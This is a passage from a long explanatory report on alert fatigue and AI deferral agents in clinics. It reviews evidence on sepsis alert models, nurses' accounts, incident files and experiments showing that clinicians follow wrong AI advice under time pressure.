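If the problem is distrust, a nurse will ignore the agent's deferrals even on a quiet afternoon, while still answering messages from colleagues. Hiring another nurse will not help much. Cutting unneeded deferrals should help, but perhaps slowly, since the nurse must see enough useful ones to regain trust. Distrust could also spread from refill questions to urgent symptoms if both arrive in the same inbox with the same layout. A hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue from a record system's poor alerts, because staff had stopped relying on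 them.

If the problem is a lack of time, responses should recover whenever the workload falls. Accurate deferrals would still wait too long on a busy day, and cutting unneeded ones would help mainly by reducing the total. Adding staff, adding a second recipient or sending deferrals at a different time of day could also help.

Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. This is only weak evidence that distrust, rather than limited time, lowers acceptance, because yearly totals don't show whether a doctor was running late when a reminder appeared. Limited time could also explain much of the 30% drop. A doctor with time to act on only one reminder per visit would accept 33% of them when three appear and 25% when four appear, which is a fall of a quarter without any loss of trust.

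The two causes probably operate together, and these records don't show how much each contributes. An agent's log could help separate their effects if it recorded the nurse's other open tasks, how long the nurse took to accept each deferral, and whether the deferral was needed. The clinic could then compare responses on busy and quiet days when the agent was equally accurate. It could also check whether a run of unneeded deferrals slows the response to the next one when the workload stays the same.

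### What an interruption does to the other patient

An alert also affects whatever the nurse was doing when it arrived. For *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors* (2010), Westbrook and colleagues watched 98 nurses give 4,271 doses of medicine at two Sydney hospitals. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity, and about 13% more clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% with no interruptions and 4.7% with four.

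Difficult drug rounds may lead to both more interruptions and more errors, so the observations alone don't prove that interruptions cause errors, but an experiment makes this more likely. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, nurses worked in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, and significantly more of them made mistakes when interrupted. When checking the volume in a syringe, 16 of 18 interrupted nurses made an error. After the researchers introduced measures designed to protect these tasks, 11 of 19 still did.

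Asking people not to interrupt has had little success. *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* randomly assigned hospital units to have nurses wear a vest with that message or not. Interruptions affected 15.0% of doses in the vest group and 20.8% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the vest group had fewer interruptions even before the trial began. Errors occurred in about 7% of doses with vests and about 6% without. Most interruptions came from sources such as relatives, other patients, phones and noise.

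A clinic can control interruptions from its agent more easily than interruptions from relatives. It can set the agent to hold routine deferrals until the nurse finishes a drug round and to interrupt only for red-flag symptoms. The clinic should consider the harm from unneeded interruptions when choosing how cautious to make the agent, because that harm may fall on a patient who never contacted the agent.

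### Sepsis alerts from Epic

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want early warning. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-record software company Epic released in 2018.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning it would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of hospitalizations. It therefore caught 33% of sepsis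 cases (its sensitivity), and about 12% of the hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis (its positive predictive value).

Some of the model's successes also helped little because staff already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the model's success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

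Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it did better than the original at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the original.

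The threshold needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across health systems, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. A clinic that copies another clinic's threshold for an agent could therefore get a very different number of deferrals.

These figures also understate the number of false alerts because they count each patient once. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 31,951 hospitalizations around Boston. Counted by patient, there were about six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers checked repeatedly whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one,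 and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. They used the general version without local tuning, but Wong and colleagues' tuned versions also produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

An agent that checks in with the same patients every day needs both a patient-level count and a count of individual deferrals. If it sends 20 deferrals about one patient and only the last is correct, the patient-level count records a success, even though the nurse opened 19 unnecessary deferrals.

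Alert volume can also jump when staff are least able to handle it. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, because the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, though staff need time to respond to those too.

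### Two systems that staff received better

Johns Hopkins researchers developed another sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters at five hospitals over two years, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022). Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examines an alert at Stanford that went to a patient's nurse and doctor together when a risk score reached 65 out of 100.

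| System | Patients or encounters flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Staff response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Epic model, Michigan | 18% | 33% | 12% | 13% acknowledged at one health system | Not studied |
| New Epic model, four health systems | About 5–19% | 60%, fixed for comparison | 13–26% | Not studied | Not studied |
| TREWS, five hospitals | About 7% | 82% | 38% of evaluated alerts confirmed by staff | 89% evaluated | Lower mortality after prompt confirmation |
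| Stanford alert, four wards | 8% | 20% | 20% | Nurse and doctor asked to meet | Fewer emergencies, no clear change in deaths |

The table is only a rough comparison. The TREWS figure of 38% depends on staff agreeing with the alert, whereas the Epic studies applied a fixed definition of sepsis to the records. Acknowledging an alert and evaluating it are also different actions.

Several features of TREWS and its rollout could explain the better response. One doctor complained that the hospital's previous alert, which used simple rules, kept prompting for the same blood test whenever someone opened the chart. TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ trouble that a clinician could verify. Doctors could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived, and could order treatment from the same page. The development team attended staff meetings, answered questions and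 adjusted the system in response to complaints.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the model, and few thought understanding it would change their decisions. They trusted it because they had seen it work, colleagues recommended it, and they could check its alerts at the bedside. This is another reason to quote the patient's own words in a deferral, before any explanation of how the agent reached its decision.

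Waiting for a verifiable sign delays the alert. Waiting may still be worthwhile for sepsis in a hospital, where a nurse is nearby and can examine the patient. An agent on the phone should not wait for more evidence before passing on a report of chest pain.

The evidence that TREWS saved lives is less certain than the evidence that staff used it. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* describes an analysis by Adams and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The analysis adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but doctors may confirm straightforward cases faster than confusing ones, which are also harder to treat. Becker's Hospital Review's *Early warnings, few false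 alerts* notes that a company founded by the lead researcher, Suchi Saria, sells the system.

Grouping patients by how staff responded can make an alert look beneficial even if it does nothing. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) compared patients who were reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients who were not. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But a patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert can end up in the second group simply because staff had no time to respond. The same problem will arise if a clinic compares patients whose deferrals a nurse accepted quickly with the rest.

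Gallo and colleagues estimated the alert's effect by comparing patients just above and just below its threshold score of 65. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is probably much like one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. Any sudden difference in outcomes at 65 is therefore likely to come from the alert and what staff did about it. At the threshold, the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests fell by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). There was no such drop in records from before the alert's introduction or from wards without it.

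The confidence interval is wide, and it included no effect when the researchers compared patients further from the threshold. Two of the three outcomes are also staff decisions. A doctor who has just examined a patient because of the alert may see no need to call the emergency team, which would lower the count without making the patient healthier. The estimated change in deaths was close to zero, but the study could have missed a modest increase or decrease.

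The Stanford alert seems to have helped even though the score behind it is not especially good. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison across 362,926 patient encounters, found that the same score did worse than NEWS, a simple score that staff can calculate without a computer. The likely explanation is that the alert prompted the nurse and doctor to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider what to do next. The Stanford study cannot separate the effect of the meeting from that of the score, but it gives clinics some reason to spend as much effort on what happens after a deferral as on the agent's accuracy.

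### Reducing alarms without missing patients

Hospitals can reduce alarms by raising the threshold, waiting a few seconds before sounding them, silencing less important types or muting repeats. Most studies of these measures report how many alarms were eliminated, but few report whether staff then missed more emergencies.

In the San Francisco recordings, delaying alarms by ten seconds would have removed 85% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms, leaving the longer runs that staff want to know about. A 30-second delay would have removed even more, but all 12 runs that lasted that long were life-threatening, and each would have gone half a minute without an alarm. For oxygen alarms, Drew and colleagues cite an estimate by Welch that lengthening the delay from five to 15 seconds could remove 70%. That estimate came from old recordings and did not include patient outcomes. In 2014 Drew's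 team was still running a randomized trial of a 20-second delay combined with a lower oxygen limit.

Silencing a whole type of alarm is safest when staff would not act on it anyway. The San Francisco hospital replaced the audible warning for one slow, well-tolerated heart rhythm with a text message, which it expected to remove more than 4,000 sounds a month. None of the alarms for this rhythm in the month studied had accompanied a cardiac arrest. Alerts can also be ranked in tiers, like the traffic-light alerts that researchers later tested in Kenyan clinics. But the hospital already used four tiers when its monitors were sounding 187 times a day per bed, so tiers help only if few alerts are placed in the upper ones.

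Raising a threshold has a more direct drawback, which is that the alert misses more patients who have the condition. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. The department set the threshold for the replacement alert to avoid repeating this. The new alert met its target for false positives, but its sensitivity was 76%, short of the planned 80%. Missing a few more patients may be reasonable if clinicians would otherwise ignore the alert, though the department did not test that trade-off directly.

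Training staff to manage alarms has had a modest effect. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. For more than half of the alarms, nurses still responded late, silenced the alarm without checking, or did not respond.

Muting repeat alerts can hide a correct one, though it looks like the obvious remedy for the pattern that Ancker and colleagues found. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing strategies for the new Epic model, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute after each alert greatly reduced the total number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the mute then blocks a later,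 correct alert.

An agent has an advantage here because it can record why it deferred each case, which lets a clinic mute one reason for one patient while still letting through any new or worsening finding. For example, a nurse who dismissed a deferral about an overdue blood test would not see it again that day, but would still hear at once if the same patient called back with chest pain.

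## What staff accounts and incident files add

An alert log records when an alert fired and whether anyone clicked on it. It doesn't show whether a nurse left a sicker patient to check the alert, or followed it despite thinking it was wrong. Nurses describe these events in interviews and surveys, and investigators sometimes find them after a patient has died, but a clinic can't use either kind of source to work out how often they happen.

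### Susan's night shift

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, follows a nurse called Susan through a 12-hour night shift. An AI system gave her the shift, and all week she has failed to find anyone with the authority to override the system. While she is checking one patient, an alert from a virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, sends her to another patient who might fall. Later she checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections.

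Susan is a fictional character whose day Wells and Park assembled from the experiences of real nurses, so readers can't tell whether one nurse met all these problems in a night or a dozen nurses met one each. Wells and Park also compiled an inventory of AI tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, and refined it after a workshop. They then examined three closely: Timpani, which schedules staff; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and the charting tools made by Epic, a health records company.

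The AI Now Institute is openly critical of the AI industry. When it announced its health project in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, it already described AI tools as a pretext for cutting jobs, and it planned to work with healthcare unions. This approach is a reasonable way to find out what can go wrong, but it is poorly suited to measuring how often it does.

The evidence is also less independent than it looks. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often give nurses no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error, citing a union survey and a Scientific American article, *AI enters the exam room*. Two of the nurses in that article, Melissa Beebe and Elven Mitchell, had already appeared in the union's own magazine.

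### What nurses tell surveys

More than 2,300 members of National Nurses United, the largest union for registered nurses in the United States, answered its survey between January and March 2024. Sixty percent disagreed with a statement that they trusted their employer to introduce AI "with patient safety as the first priority." The union gave no response rate, and members worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

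About 12% of respondents said that a computer generated their handoffs using AI. Of the nurses with automated handoffs, 48%, or roughly 130 people, said these didn't match their own assessment. A mismatch could be a missing drug or a difference in emphasis, and it could happen daily or have happened only once.

Nurses may not know which of their tools use AI. In *Risky Business*, Hwang (2024) reports that Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse and union vice president, received an automated handoff that left out a medication because a colleague had recorded it in an unexpected part of the chart. Breslin knew the usual treatment, looked for the missing medication, and avoided giving a dose that could have been harmful. But the hospital said it had no generative AI tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’*. The software may have only copied certain fields,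 but an AI agent that looked only in the expected field would leave out the same drug.

Other surveys found more favorable views of AI. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports strong belief in AI's potential among more than 500 US nurses, nearly 65% of whom were using more AI tools than a year before. In a 2026 survey described in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Using AI may have increased nurses' trust in it, or nurses who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it. The union's figures are also nearly three years old, and Twenter (2026), in *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*, puts daily use among nurses at 32%, twice the earlier level.

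Staff who report relief mostly talk about paperwork. More than 80% of nurses in a pilot described by HealthTech (2026) said that software that listens and writes notes saved them meaningful time, though the executive interviewed would not attribute the fall in overtime to it. But nurses at the University of California welcomed a sepsis model because it helps them identify emergency patients who don't need a laborious sepsis protocol. Staff had previously put every emergency patient through that protocol.

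### Checking takes time too

Sofiya is the closest thing to a clinical AI agent in these accounts. It phones patients at Mount Sinai in New York before a heart procedure to give them instructions and answer their questions. The director of the unit told Scientific American that Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital for 37 years, testified to the city council that nurses still have to check its work. The net saving is smaller if the 200 hours don't already subtract the time spent checking.

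Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. That rate is much lower than for the sepsis alerts described earlier, but he still objects because hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert. He told Hwang that he could spend close to an hour on false alerts, because he has to call the doctor about each one and then both of them write a report. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, says it tests and monitors these tools and leaves decisions to care teams.

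A clinic can lose the benefit of an accurate agent if each unneeded deferral takes staff too long to close. In the 200-request clinic, 19 unneeded deferrals at five minutes each took an hour and 35 minutes. If each one also required a phone call and a written report, and so took 15 minutes, the total would be four and three-quarter hours with no change in the agent's accuracy. A nurse should be able to close an unneeded deferral with one click and a short reason.

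Vague messages also create work. Beebe's cancer unit tried a chest sensor whose notifications reported changes in vital signs without specifics, so she had to check what had changed and often found nothing. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year, saying it had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, said in a November 2026 interview that he worried developers who leave nurses out may give them tools that add to their work without solving a problem (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). Hospitals redesigning emergency triage should therefore include a triage nurse, who knows what happens when an alert arrives during a patient assessment. Goettl also sees promise in models that detect a heart rate rising from 87 to 92 to 107 before it reaches 125 and sets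 off an alarm.

### Who receives the message, and who can overrule it

Hwang describes a Kaiser system that uses AI to sort patients' messages. Kaiser says regional staff resolve about a third of them before they reach a doctor's inbox. Nurses told Hwang that messages not meant for a doctor go to a medical assistant, who decides whether a nurse should see them. Heather Aguirre, a charge nurse, objected that medical assistants have no training in triage, and asked what the algorithm was looking for. A message can therefore pass through both the algorithm and a medical assistant before anyone qualified to judge its urgency reads it. If an agent correctly defers a case to such a queue, the log will show good sensitivity even though the patient is still waiting.

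How to overrule the software can be just as unclear. In the union survey, 40% of nurses at facilities that score patients' risk or readiness for discharge said they could not modify the scores. Some of these restrictions may be sensible, since a risk score that everyone can edit soon means little. But a nurse who disagrees with a score still needs somewhere to record the disagreement and someone who will act on it, both of which Susan spent all week looking for.

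When Keck Medicine in Los Angeles brought in software to rate how much care each patient needs, its nurses bargained until management issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on nursing hours. The American Nurses Association wants nurses to have final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. Neither statement helps overnight unless the nurse on duty can change the setting or reach someone who can.

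### Blame for obeying and for refusing

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, for which the protocol required intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

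This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on a specific case. The doctor happened to be within earshot, but the incident still shows how exposed to blame a nurse can be. People could have asked why Hart ignored a catheter he could see if the fluid had harmed her, or why he defied the protocol if he had refused to give it and she had died of sepsis.

An agent can make it easier for a nurse to disagree by separating its finding from its instruction. "Possible sepsis: low blood pressure. Check kidney function before giving fluids" leaves room for disagreement, while "start fluids" makes disagreement look like disobedience. For urgent deferrals, the clinic could also name a doctor for the nurse to call when the advice looks wrong.

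Logging can add to the fear. Diaz (2026), in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*, reports a survey in which 65% described behavioral tracking. The log suggested earlier would time how long a nurse takes to accept each deferral, which could easily feel like more tracking. Nurses who think managers are timing them may accept deferrals before reading them, and the acknowledgment would then no longer show that a nurse had read the deferral. A clinic should decide what it will use the log for, and tell staff, before it starts timing them.

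### How a death enters an incident file

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, collects reports of sentinel events (roughly, unexpected events that kill or seriously harm a patient). Its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) counts 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. Citing a newspaper report, it describes the death of a man who was in intensive care after a falling branch injured his head. Alarms signaled his racing heart and falling oxygen, but staff did not respond for about an hour, until another alarm showed that he had stopped breathing.

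Someone had inappropriately turned the alarm off in 36 of the 98 events. The alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, staff could not hear the alarm in all areas in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21 (one event can have several causes). The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it.

A missed alarm usually enters the file only if a patient suffers serious harm, staff connect the harm to the alarm, and the hospital chooses to report it. The file therefore omits most harmless misses, so the 80 deaths don't mean that four in five alarm failures are fatal.

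Handoffs have the same problem on a larger scale. The Joint Commission's *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017) cites an estimate that a typical teaching hospital has more than 4,000 handoffs a day, or about 1.5 million a year, and nobody counts how many go wrong. It also cites a CRICO Strategies analysis that found communication failures played some part in 30% of malpractice claims. Those claims involved 1,744 deaths and $1.7 billion in costs over five years. But the communication failures were not limited to handoffs, and a claim exists only if a patient or relative suspects a mistake and decides to pursue it, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to the share of handoffs that harm someone.

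The number of safety reports a state receives depends heavily on its reporting rules. Massachusetts hospitals and other facilities filed 583 reports under one state program in 2025, according to the state's patient safety division (QPSD, 2026). Pennsylvania received 326,672, according to *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026). Pennsylvania has less than twice the population of Massachusetts, so almost all of the difference must come from what each system collects.

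The incident categories also overlap. Periop Leader (2025) attributes 4% of the deaths in the Joint Commission's 2024 file to alarm failures and 23% to delays in treatment. Nearly half of the delays involved a slow response to a deteriorating patient, including missed heart rhythms, which another hospital might have filed as alarm failures.

Incident files are much better at showing how a system can fail. A Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysis of 35 deaths related to alarm monitoring describes a portable heart monitor that switched itself off to save its battery after ten minutes without a usable signal. Staff had to remove and reinsert the battery to restart monitoring. An agent can fail just as quietly, because a nurse who sees an empty inbox can't tell whether every patient is well or the agent has stopped sending messages. A test deferral that the nurse has to acknowledge at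 the start of each shift would reveal the difference.

The 2017 alert also advises hospitals against relying only on electronic or paper handoffs, and recommends a phone or video call when people can't meet in person. Most agents' deferrals are electronic messages with no conversation, which is what the alert warns against. Calling a nurse about every refill would be impractical, but the advice probably still holds for urgent cases.

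### Why failures of AI messages rarely appear

Few detailed public accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe staff losing, ignoring or wrongly trusting an AI system's message. Hart's and Breslin's cases are older, and in both the nurse caught the problem. The scarcity of recent accounts is weak evidence of safety, because reporting systems have only begun to track AI problems. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) is a preliminary exploration of Pennsylvania's database. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors and near misses only in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the head of AI governance at Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, says that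 systems for reporting AI safety problems have not kept pace with the use of AI.

Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) asks hospitals to include the product's name and "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in event descriptions. A nurse who thinks of the tool as "the sepsis flag" may use none of these terms, and a search for them would then miss the report. The authority also notes that when a clinician follows bad advice from software, people may not recognize the error until much later.

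Missed deferrals are even harder to find. Suppose the agent had renewed the lisinopril for the woman who grabbed the counter, and she collapsed at home on Saturday. The clinic's log would show a completed renewal. The emergency doctor would find dehydration and damaged kidneys, treat both, and perhaps blame the stomach illness. That doctor might work for another hospital and not know that the patient had described her symptoms to an agent on the phone.

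The Kenyan studies of AI advice could report deaths because researchers running a trial follow their patients. A clinic can do a limited version of this by working backwards. Each week, it could list the patients who went to an emergency department or died within, say, seven days of speaking to the agent, and have a nurse listen to those calls. The list would miss some patients treated elsewhere, and most of the events on it would be unrelated to the agent. But reviewing these calls would probably find missed deferrals faster than reviewing a random sample, and it wouldn't require anyone to suspect the agent first.

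## Experiments on how clinicians judge AI advice under time pressure

When a clinic traces the cause of an emergency visit, it may find that a nurse approved a bad renewal that an agent had prepared. The record can't show whether the nurse would have spotted the problem without seeing the agent's draft. Researchers can get closer to an answer with experiments, because they know in advance which advice is wrong.

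### Measuring the harm from wrong advice

In the usual design, clinicians judge cases whose correct answers the researchers know. Some cases come with correct AI advice, some with incorrect advice, and ideally some with none. The harm from incorrect advice is how much less accurate clinicians are with it than with no advice.

Wrong advice can lead to what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission, such as approving a wrong dose, or errors of omission, such as missing a near-fall that the agent's summary left out.

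Researchers also count these errors differently. The strictest method counts only cases in which a clinician answered correctly without the AI and then switched to its wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with breast-imaging residents, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, including mistakes the residents would have made anyway. Rates from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

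### Radiologists and a made-up AI system

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

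| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that nobody read the mammograms without AI, so we can't tell how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. The table therefore probably overstates the harm somewhat.

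An eye-tracking experiment suggests how some of these errors happen. Radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared a mammogram with cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. A nurse who sees "no concerns" at the top of an agent's summary might likewise read the rest less closely.

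Experts seem better at resisting false alarms from AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal 63% of the time when they read it without AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

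### Biased models and flawed chatbot advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included the comparison without AI that the mammography experiment lacked. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was causing a patient's breathing to fail. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. A reasonably accurate model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

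Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). On those figures, a tool that gave biased advice in more than about one case in five would do more harm than good, if every error mattered equally.

Unlike these narrow prediction models, an agent built on a language model writes fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to receive either ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations or a version with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes, could use other resources, and could ignore the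 chatbot. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over six cases, and the flawed-advice group received sound advice in three of them. If all the harm came from the other three, the loss there was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training didn't fully protect physicians from flawed advice.

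In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, but they also gave up a correct answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy improved because the advice corrected more answers than it made wrong.

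*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. This undermines a common assumption behind requiring human approval, that a competent reviewer and a competent system must be safer together than either is alone.

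### Ten seconds per image

The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have to hurry. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumor.

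The participants judged every image alone, then judged it again two weeks later with an estimate from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
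| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| How far people moved toward the AI (0 = not at all, 1 = all the way) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Rosbach and colleagues called a judgment correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, a cut-off for one kind of DNA test, as the true figure. By that measure, participants followed wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure. But they moved further toward the AI's estimate under time pressure. If a pathologist's own estimate were 20% and the AI's were 40%, the average participant would end up at about 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. If the true figure were 20%, both answers would be on the wrong side of 25%, so the greater reliance would not add to the count of overturned judgments.

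Rosbach and colleagues also report that the overturned judgments were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it). But there were only 19 such judgments in each condition and they varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a change in average reliance is stronger, though the change is modest.

The denominator of the 7% figure includes images on which the AI was right and others that the participant had already misjudged, so the figure is not the chance that wrong advice succeeds. The rate must be higher among cases where the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong. However, some participants would have changed their estimates over two weeks without any AI, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how many.

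Participants with more experience relied on the AI less, while participants who felt more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more. A nurse's confidence when approving AI advice is therefore poor evidence that they checked it.

A countdown also only roughly imitates the pressure in a busy clinic, which comes from the number of cases waiting. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in other fields that found time pressure increased reliance on automation in some tasks and reduced it in others. Their own experiment suggests that hurried clinic staff will rely somewhat more on an agent, but it doesn't show how much more a nurse would rely on one at the end of a shift.

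### Approving messages that AI has drafted

Estimating tumor cells is a long way from approving a refill. Biro and colleagues (2025), whose study PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes, came much closer. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which the doctors could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

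- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

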